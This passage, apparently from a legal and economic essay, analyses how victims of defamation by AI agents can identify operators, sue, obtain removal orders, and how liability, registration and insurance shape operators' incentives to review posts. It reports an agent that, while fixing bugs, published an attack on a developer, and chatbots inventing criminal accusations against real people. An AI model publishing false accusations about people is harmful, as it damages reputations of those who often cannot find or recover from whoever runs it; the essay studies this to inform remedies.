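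A locally run model leaves no API logs or bills with a model provider. Shambaugh pointed out to Weiss that both the agent software and the model can be open source, which leaves no central company to impose limits. In that case, no central company holds the evidence either. The operator still needs somewhere to post, so the host will have login records. These may be the only outside evidence of who the operator is. A host that isn't part of the lawsuit may have no duty to keep them until it receives a subpoena or court order, so they may be gone if the victim waits six months to see a lawyer.

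### Which court can hear the case

After identifying the operator, the victim may find that the operator lives in another state. The victim can always sue there. Suing at home is cheaper, but the US Constitution limits a court's power over people with no connection to its state.

In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let the actress Shirley Jones sue in California over a *National Enquirer* article that a reporter and editor had prepared in Florida. The article was about her life in California, drew on California sources and harmed her most there. But in *Young v. New Haven Advocate* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a Virginia prison warden couldn't sue two Connecticut newspapers in Virginia over articles on their websites, because the newspapers had written for Connecticut readers.

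An operator who told an agent to attack a Texas official's work in Texas has probably aimed that conduct at Texas. That is harder to say of an operator who told an agent to fix bugs and didn't know whom it would write about. A court that treats the agent as the operator's instrument could count the agent's research and choice of target as the operator's own conduct. Otherwise, the victim may have to sue outside their home state.

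Operators abroad are a bigger problem, because an American judgment is worth little unless a court where they have assets will enforce it. Suing in a country with stricter libel law doesn't help much if the operator's assets are in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. An English judgment against an operator who wasn't at fault would probably fail both tests.

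### Early dismissal and the cost of losing

Most states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let defendants end weak lawsuits over speech early. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation".) Under California's version, a defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, or lose the case and normally pay the defendant's legal fees.

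These laws could especially hurt victims of agents, because a motion under California's law also pauses the gathering of evidence. A victim who needs the agent's log to prove carelessness may have to show a good case before seeing it, unless the judge makes an exception. The operator would be in the slightly awkward position of claiming protection for exercising free speech while denying having said anything. A court might accept this anyway, because running a blog is an act that supports speech. Federal courts disagree about whether these state laws apply in federal court.

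### How Jeffery Battle's case went to arbitration

Jeffery Battle knew whom to sue when Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist, but he didn't get a court to decide whether Microsoft had defamed him. In *Battle v. Microsoft* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, a private process in which a neutral person decides instead of a judge or jury.

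Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. The terms in force in 2022 and 2023 required American customers to arbitrate any dispute about Microsoft's services, including Bing and Copilot, and defined "dispute" to be "as broad as it can be". Microsoft presented evidence that customers had to click "Next" to accept updated terms before they could continue, and that Battle had done so on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued. Battle, who had no lawyer, accused the company of imposing new arbitration terms retroactively. The judge found no evidence of fraud and held that Battle had also accepted the earlier terms.

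The judge reasoned that the claims arose from Battle's "use of Microsoft services". That is questionable, because libel causes harm when other people read it, and Bing could have defamed Battle even if he had never had an account. Battle hadn't substantively answered Microsoft's arguments, but a plaintiff with a lawyer could argue on this basis that the user agreement is irrelevant.

For people defamed by an AI agent, the risk of being forced into arbitration depends on whom they sue. A developer or platform whose terms contain a broad arbitration clause could also try to compel arbitration against a victim who has an account. An independent operator usually couldn't, because the victim has no agreement with the operator.

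Arbitration also limits the remedy. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* notes that Battle wanted the false information permanently removed from Bing. Microsoft's terms let an arbitrator order relief for him individually, "but not relief that would affect non-parties". Microsoft could argue that changing what everyone sees when they search for his name would affect non-parties. The court declared his request for an injunction moot and put the case on hold. When Haynes Boone checked in 2025, the docket didn't show whether the arbitration had finished.

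### Retractions and damages

Asking for a retraction takes little effort, and in some states failing to ask can hurt a victim's case. Florida requires written notice at least five days before a lawsuit against a newspaper, a broadcaster or another "medium", and an appeal court applied this to a blog in *Comins v. VanVoorhis* (2014). California limits damages against news publications and broadcasters if the plaintiff doesn't promptly demand a correction. An agent's blog about software probably isn't a news publication, but a victim would be safer demanding a correction anyway.

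A proper retraction withdraws the false claim where its readers will see it. MJ Rathbun's apology didn't do this well, because the original article stayed online. The *Cahill* court also thought victims could help themselves by replying to the same readers on the same site. Shambaugh's rebuttal worked, but he had the time and skill to write it that day. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports his point that disproving a claim takes far more effort than making it, and that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people.

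Damages are hard to recover because lost opportunities leave little evidence. An employer who finds an accusation may not call back. Wolf River Electric has customers who explained why they cancelled their contracts, but most individuals won't have such evidence. These individuals can claim for distress and harm to their reputation, using testimony from people who read the post and treated them differently.

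Suppose a victim has a 60% chance of identifying the operator, then an 80% chance of overcoming objections to the forum, a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of collecting the money. The chance of being paid is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12%. A claim for $150,000 is therefore worth $18,000 on average, which is probably less than the legal fees. American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even if they win. These figures are invented, but they show how moderate risks at each step can make a sound claim not worth bringing.

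Bankruptcy adds to the collection risk. A debt for "willful and malicious" injury survives an individual's bankruptcy, but in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) the Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't cover injuries caused by negligence or recklessness. An operator who was only careless could therefore discharge the judgment in bankruptcy.

### Orders to take the post down

Many victims want the post removed more than they want money. German courts can order removal quickly, but American courts are wary of orders that restrict speech, especially before a trial. Traditionally, American courts wouldn't forbid a libel at all, and the victim could only get damages. Many now allow a narrow order against a particular statement once a court has found it false and defamatory. California's Supreme Court accepted this in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), a case about a woman who kept telling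 people that a neighbouring bar sold tainted food and was involved in prostitution.

In *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court held that a judge may order a defendant to delete a statement that a court has found defamatory, but may not forbid the defendant from repeating it. A Texas victim could therefore get an agent's article deleted and then have to sue again if the agent published a new version.

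If the operator has disappeared or ignores the order, the victim will turn to the platform. Federal rules extend an injunction to people who act "in active concert" with the defendant. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an injunction against people who had posted about them on the website Ripoff Report. The posters never appeared in court, and the site refused to remove the posts. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the injunction didn't bind the site, because failing to remove the posts didn't count as acting in concert with the posters.

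The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). A lawyer had won a default judgment over Yelp reviews, and the trial judge ordered Yelp to remove them although the lawyer hadn't sued Yelp. The court overturned that part of the order. Three of the seven justices relied on Section 230, and a fourth objected that Yelp had never had a chance to defend itself.

GitHub could therefore probably ignore an order against MJ Rathbun's operator, but it might comply voluntarily, since platforms often remove material that a court has found false. The victim should save the page and the account's history first, because removal can destroy evidence.

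### Stopping an agent or a model from repeating the claim

After the post is deleted, the agent could still repeat the accusation. It may have stored the claim in its memory files, and it still has the same instructions and accounts. An effective order would require the operator to remove the accusation from those files and to approve any new post naming the victim before the agent publishes it. Shutting the agent down would prevent repetition more reliably, but it would also stop lawful posts, so a court might consider such an order too broad. In a settlement, the operator could agree to more than a court would order.

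An order against a model developer would have to cover rewordings of the claim, because there is no stored sentence to delete. But federal injunctions must describe in reasonable detail what they forbid. An order not to state that Jane Smith was convicted of fraud is specific enough, but it would not cover a claim that she "went to prison over missing money". An order not to defame her would cover both claims but is probably too vague to enforce.

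### Registering agents and their operators

Many of these difficulties start with not knowing who runs the agent. The Shamblog calls for rules on identifying AI, operators' liability and tracing an agent to its owner, and for requiring platforms to enforce them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that training agents to behave well isn't enough, and society also needs external systems that can attribute an agent's actions to someone.

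The most detailed proposal is by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) and grew out of a workshop that August. An operator would register an agent with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier, much like a car's number plate. Other people could check that the identifier existed without learning the operator's name, and the registry would disclose the name through legal process if the agent caused harm. The registration could also list the models the agent uses, so a victim would know which developers to ask for logs. The system would have to track agents that are copied, split or merged.

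Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would instead model registration on company law and offer limited liability as an incentive to register. Registration would help a defamed person identify someone to sue, but limited liability might mean they recover less money.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a narrower bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. CyberScoop described the draft as a way to establish human ownership of agents on social media and other large platforms. Companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, and the *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let the Commission accept their own statements that they comply. Agents would have to keep auditable records, which could help a plaintiff.

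But the bill is mainly about shopping and similar tasks, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that it doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. The bill is also written for agents that people get from a provider. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a rented server may have no provider to register, and an agent using an ordinary account wouldn't enter through the special interface the bill creates. The bill was pending in a Senate committee in July and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

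The main objection to compulsory registration is that anonymous speech is often valuable. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An employee who uses an agent to publish evidence of a company's wrongdoing has the same reasons to stay anonymous. A registry of such people would be a tempting target for hackers and governments, and people who write their own posts might have to prove that they aren't agents.

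In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule requiring people who collected petition signatures to wear name badges. The Court contrasted the badge with a signed statement that collectors filed afterwards, which didn't expose them while they were talking to strangers. A confidential registry of operators is closer to the filed statement, so it has a better chance of being upheld than a law requiring the operator's name on every post.

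A registry of agent operators would also be less novel than it sounds. Yahoo required the users in *Dendrite* to provide their real names and addresses, and generally kept them confidential. A registry that released a name only after a plaintiff passed the *Dendrite* test would give an agent's operator about the same protection. It wouldn't identify a determined harasser who ran a local model behind an account that looked human, but it could help plaintiffs find careless hobbyists, especially if agent software registered them by default when they let it post.

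## Whether the law rewards safer deployment

Identifying an agent's operator helps a victim after the harm, but it prevents harm only if operators expect to pay for their agents' mistakes and so take more care. Economists who study accident law assume that people take a precaution when it costs less than the liability it avoids. Operators also act out of decency or laziness, but the assumption makes it possible to test whether a rule gives them a financial reason to be careful.

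### What review costs and what it saves

Judge Learned Hand's negligence test, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm, comes from a shipping case. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, because crews were constantly moving barges around the harbour. He accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the attendant did not have to be aboard at all times.

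In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) asks what people will do if they consider only their own costs. In one of his examples, an accident causes a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%. Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 5, whereas high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. People who consider only their own costs will choose moderate care if they must pay for every accident, and no care if they never have to pay.

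Invented figures show how the same test applies to an agent. Suppose the agent publishes 1,000 posts a month about named people, and 1 in 500 is defamatory. If each defamatory post does $20,000 of harm, the expected harm is $40,000 a month. Paying someone to read every draft costs $2,000 a month and prevents 90% of the harm, or $36,000, so review is worthwhile for society. But if victims recover an average of 3% of their harm, review saves the operator 3% of $36,000, or $1,080, and an operator who considers only money will skip it. Review saves the operator more than it costs once victims recover more than $2,000 ÷ $36,000, or about 5.6%, of their harm.

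A 3% recovery rate is plausible. A victim who sued had a 12% chance of being paid under the invented odds given earlier, and many victims never sue.

The example leaves out the operator's legal costs, which can matter more than damages. American defendants usually pay their own lawyers even if they win. One lawsuit a year that costs $30,000 to defend adds $2,500 a month. If review prevents 90% of that, it saves $2,250 a month, which is more than the review costs. A company that victims can easily find may therefore review posts mainly to avoid being sued, while an anonymous operator has much less reason to review them.

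The 5.6% threshold also assumes strict liability, under which the operator pays even for errors that the reviewer misses. Under negligence, an operator with a proper review step isn't liable for those errors. An operator without one can be sued for the full $40,000, because each victim can show that a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would probably have caught this one. The threshold therefore falls to $2,000 ÷ $40,000, or 5%, so negligence can give operators a slightly stronger reason to review than strict liability.

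One drawback of negligence is that it encourages only the kinds of care that a court can check. Shavell's example of care that a court can't easily check is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Similarly, an agent's log may show that someone approved a draft, but not whether they read it properly, so an operator could pay someone to approve drafts unread and still appear careful.

A negligence rule also doesn't discourage operators from publishing too much. With review in place, the posts still cause other people $4,000 of harm a month, an average of $4 a post. If each post earns the operator $3 and costs $2 to review, the operator makes $1 a post and keeps publishing. Under strict liability with full recovery, the operator would lose an average of $3 a post and have to publish less or choose safer subjects.

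### Operators who can't pay or can't be found

The threat of liability is limited largely to what a person owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. In his model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability and too little under negligence. In the agent example, a hobbyist with $1,500 that a court could reach would never spend $2,000 a month to avoid damages, however strict the law was.

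Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish a defendant's inability to pay from the "disappearing defendant" problem, in which the person responsible is never brought to court. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and may also have had little money. Registering agents would make such operators easier to find, but no more able to pay. If a victim can't collect from the operator and has no good claim against anyone else, the victim bears the loss.

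These models probably understate how careful ordinary people are. Losing $1,500 may hurt a student more than losing a million dollars hurts a large company, and most people don't want to smear a stranger. But someone who has never imagined that a bug-fixing agent might publish an attack on someone won't take precautions for either reason.

### Liability that starts with a complaint

Some rules make a party liable only if it ignores a complaint. Suppose each defamatory post in the example does $15,000 of its $20,000 harm before the victim complains, because most people read it in the first few days. An operator who deletes each post as soon as the victim complains owes nothing. Deleting the posts takes a few minutes a month and prevents $10,000 of harm, but victims still bear the other $30,000. Reading drafts would save the operator almost nothing, even if courts worked perfectly and every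 victim sued.

A rule that imposes liability only after notice encourages prompt correction but can remove the reason to review posts before publication. The rule makes more sense for a hosting platform, which can't know whether a post accusing a stranger of taking a bribe is true. The accused person knows immediately, so waiting for an objection takes less work than investigating every post. The agent's operator is better placed than the platform to check a post, because before publication it can compare the draft with the pages its agent used.

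### Avoiding knowledge and relying on labels

Now suppose all 1,000 posts concern politicians and other public figures, who must prove actual malice. An operator who reads nothing and receives no complaints would owe little even if every victim sued, so paying $2,000 for review would bring almost no legal benefit.

Reviewing an agent's drafts would add little risk for the operator, because a reviewer who doubts an accusation can delete it. The main problem is that American law gives operators little reward for checking claims about public figures. An operator whose agent also writes about private people may still review everything rather than separate out the posts about public figures.

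Disclaimers can also weaken the incentive to review posts. If victims recover 10% of their harm, review saves the operator $3,600 a month and is worth its $2,000 cost. But if the operator adds a label warning that an AI wrote the post and may have made mistakes, and courts then halve what victims recover, review saves only $1,800 and the operator is better off with the label alone. That harms victims unless readers take the label seriously. Courts could reduce this problem by lowering recovery only where there is evidence that the label made readers doubt the accusation.

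### What developers and platforms stand to lose

A model developer can spread the cost of a precaution over many customers. Suppose a check on accusations costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents 500 defamatory posts that would each have done $20,000 of harm. The check prevents $10 million of harm, but the developer gains financially only if it would otherwise have paid for more than 10% of that harm. A developer far removed from the publication may expect to pay much less, because victims would struggle to prove that the design was careless and that it caused the harm.

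Developers also want to please their customers, which helps explain which safeguards they build. Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can ask for approval before risky technical steps, such as running commands, but questions whether these safeguards also apply when an agent is about to publish a factual claim about someone. Customers will pay to protect their own files, but the person an agent defames usually isn't a customer and has no say in what the developer builds.

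A hosting platform in the United States normally has Section 230 immunity for a user's post, so removing the post avoids little or no liability. If Congress repealed the immunity, some platforms might become too cautious. Suppose a post earns its host five cents, and a complaint creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay $20,000. The expected cost of keeping the post is $20, or 400 times what it earns. The host would delete the post without investigating, even if the complaint was probably false.

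### When caution does more harm than good

The host makes the same calculation for a true post. An accurate report that a landlord ignored fire inspections may be worth thousands of dollars to the tenants, but it still earns the host five cents. The simple accident model leaves this out because it mostly covers activities, such as driving, that largely benefit the person who creates the risk. Publishers receive only a small part of the benefit of true criticism, so they would publish too little of it if they had to pay for all their errors. This is a good reason for defamation law to require fault, even though some victims go uncompensated.

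Review can have the same effect. Shavell notes that people may take more than the required care if they fear that a court will wrongly find them careless. Suppose a nervous reviewer in the agent example also blocks 50 accurate but critical posts a month, each worth $700 to the public. The public then loses $35,000, which together with the $2,000 cost of review exceeds the $36,000 of harm prevented. Nobody can price such posts reliably, but the example shows that an assessment of review has to count the accurate posts it blocks as well as the errors it catches. The reviewer would probably be most nervous about posts whose subjects can afford lawyers.

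Dickinson adds that early laws can keep a technology in its first form and discourage experiments. For instance, a statute requiring a person to approve every post would be hard to change if automated fact-checking later became more accurate than human review. This argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against liability in general, because someone who expects to pay for harm can choose whichever safeguard works best.

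### How companies and insurers have responded

In April 2025 Robby Starbuck sued Meta for more than $5 million, alleging that its chatbot had generated false claims that he took part in the Capitol riot. According to Fortune, Meta responded that it had already released updates to improve its models. They settled that August. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias and on reducing hallucinations. They said in a joint statement that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy since it began talking to him.

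Meta's statement about Starbuck's lawsuit is some evidence that a lawsuit can get a company's attention. But the statement was part of a settlement and included no error rates from before or after the lawsuit. Meta also wouldn't discuss any payment, so outsiders can't compare the cost of the case with the cost of better safeguards. Starbuck is well known, and a private person with the same complaint might have got much less.

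At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google to complain about Gemma, a model whose weights anyone can download. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had invented an allegation set during a 1987 election campaign. She said that no such accusation existed, that the campaign was in 1998, and that the links Gemma gave led to error pages or unrelated articles. Within hours of the letter's publication, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, though developers could still use it through an API. Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* quotes Ars Technica's view that the withdrawal "appears to be tied" to the letter. Google's stated reason was that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe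 its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

The withdrawal made Gemma harder for the public to reach but didn't make it more accurate. Senator Marsha Blackburn objected in a second letter, quoted at length in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. Limiting public access is what one would expect if Google were worried about liability, since a company is probably at more risk when it shows a model's text to readers than when it supplies the model to others. But Google didn't give that reason, and it may have been responding to the senator's criticism rather than to legal risk.

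Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main model, didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the error. One answer from a different model is weak evidence of that, but a plaintiff with many such comparisons could use them to argue that a safer design was feasible.

Newer models differ a great deal in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. When the firm published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in late October 2026, this "hallucination rate" was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates don't measure defamation, and an agent that looks people up online may make quite different mistakes from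 a model that answers from memory.

Google has faced lawsuits and has low rates, but this does not prove that liability caused safer design. OpenAI won *Walters*, and its rate still fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers also have commercial reasons to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher score on the firm's general intelligence index partly to fewer hallucinations, and a good score attracts customers.

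Insurers have reacted more clearly, mostly by refusing to cover the risk. American businesses commonly buy general liability insurance, which covers "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation (insuranceintel, *ISO Makes AI Excludable*). In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" a system that is trained on data and can create content.

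Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that insurers had made no filings for AI exclusions in mid-2025, but that a review found 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies contain it.

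According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, insurers say that AI systems are opaque, losses are hard to model, and one fault could cause many claims at once. Courts may limit the effect of AI exclusions. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains that courts usually read exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that is only partly about AI.

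The exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A business without cover has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to be careful if it has enough money to lose. A smaller business may be unable to pay its victims. The standard clause also makes no exception for human review, so a local newspaper whose editor checks every AI draft could lose cover like a careless competitor. An insurer that charged less for cover when an editor checks the drafts would give both businesses a reason to check.

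### Which reforms would change whose behaviour

The table compares five possible reforms by who would have a new reason to act. The effects are inferences from the economic model.

| Reform | Who would act | Probable response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | Operators whom victims can find and who can pay | Review posts or publish fewer of them | Conflicts with *Gertz* and discourages true criticism |
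| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, and operators through their premiums | Check safeguards and charge careless operators more | Excludes some poor operators, and works badly if insurers can't observe care |
| Safe harbour for review and prompt correction | Operators with a real risk of having to pay | Adopt the steps that qualify | Worth little if victims rarely recover anything |
| Duties on developers and framework suppliers | Companies that choose the default settings | Add approval steps, source checks and logs | Operators can remove them from open-source software |
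| Notice and removal | Hosting platforms | Remove posts after complaints | Acts late and encourages false complaints |

Strict liability might achieve less than its supporters expect. In the earlier hypothetical lawsuit, the victim had a 50% chance of winning after identifying the operator and overcoming objections to the forum. If removing the need to prove fault raised that chance to 80%, average recovery in the agent example would rise from 3% to 4.8%, still below the 5.6% at which review pays for itself. It would help if more victims sued, as they might, but neither strict liability nor California's ban on blaming the AI makes an operator easier to find or richer.

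Compulsory insurance does more to encourage review in this example. A victim who wins has only a 50% chance of collecting, so insurance that made payment certain would double average recovery to 6%. The insurer would then expect to save $2,160 a month from an operator's review and could offer a discount larger than the review's $2,000 cost.

The discount depends on the insurer knowing whether the review happens. Shavell (2004) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it but weakens the incentive to take care if they can't. Compulsory insurance can also keep people with little money out of useful activities, such as a student's experiment with a bug-fixing agent. A requirement limited to agents that publish claims about named people would exclude fewer people. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions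 are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that did this could observe care directly, but it would need to be able to recognise a false accusation.

The value of a safe harbour depends on how much liability operators would otherwise face. At a 3% recovery rate, an operator who does nothing expects to pay $1,200 a month in damages, so even complete immunity wouldn't justify spending $2,000 on review. The safe harbour would also have to require review before publication, because if prompt correction alone were enough to qualify, it would become another notice rule.

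Making review cheaper may work better than increasing liability. Suppose the agent's software flags 100 of the 1,000 posts as accusations, and those posts contain 80% of the expected harm. Reviewing only those posts costs $200 a month. If the reviewer again catches 90% of the errors, review prevents 72% of the harm, or $28,800. At a 3% recovery rate, the operator saves $864, which is more than the review costs, even though most victims get nothing.

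There is a case for putting some duties on developers and framework suppliers, because they can build a filter once for thousands of operators. Yao proposes that agents get confirmation before high-risk acts that affect other people, and that a general setting such as "send replies autonomously" shouldn't count as permission to publish defamatory claims. Such a rule would be most useful for hobbyists who never change the default settings. It would do little about operators who deliberately remove the filter, and a badly designed filter could flag so many harmless posts that people approve everything without reading it.

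A notice-and-removal rule can help a victim even if nobody finds the operator. In the United States, it would require a change to Section 230. The rule would need safeguards against false complaints, especially because agents could write thousands of them. It could give the operator a chance to respond, as the English and German procedures do, and require complainants to swear that the statement is false. Platforms could also suspend accounts after several valid complaints. That would give even an anonymous operator with no money a reason to check posts before publishing them, though a weak one if opening a new account takes a few minutes.
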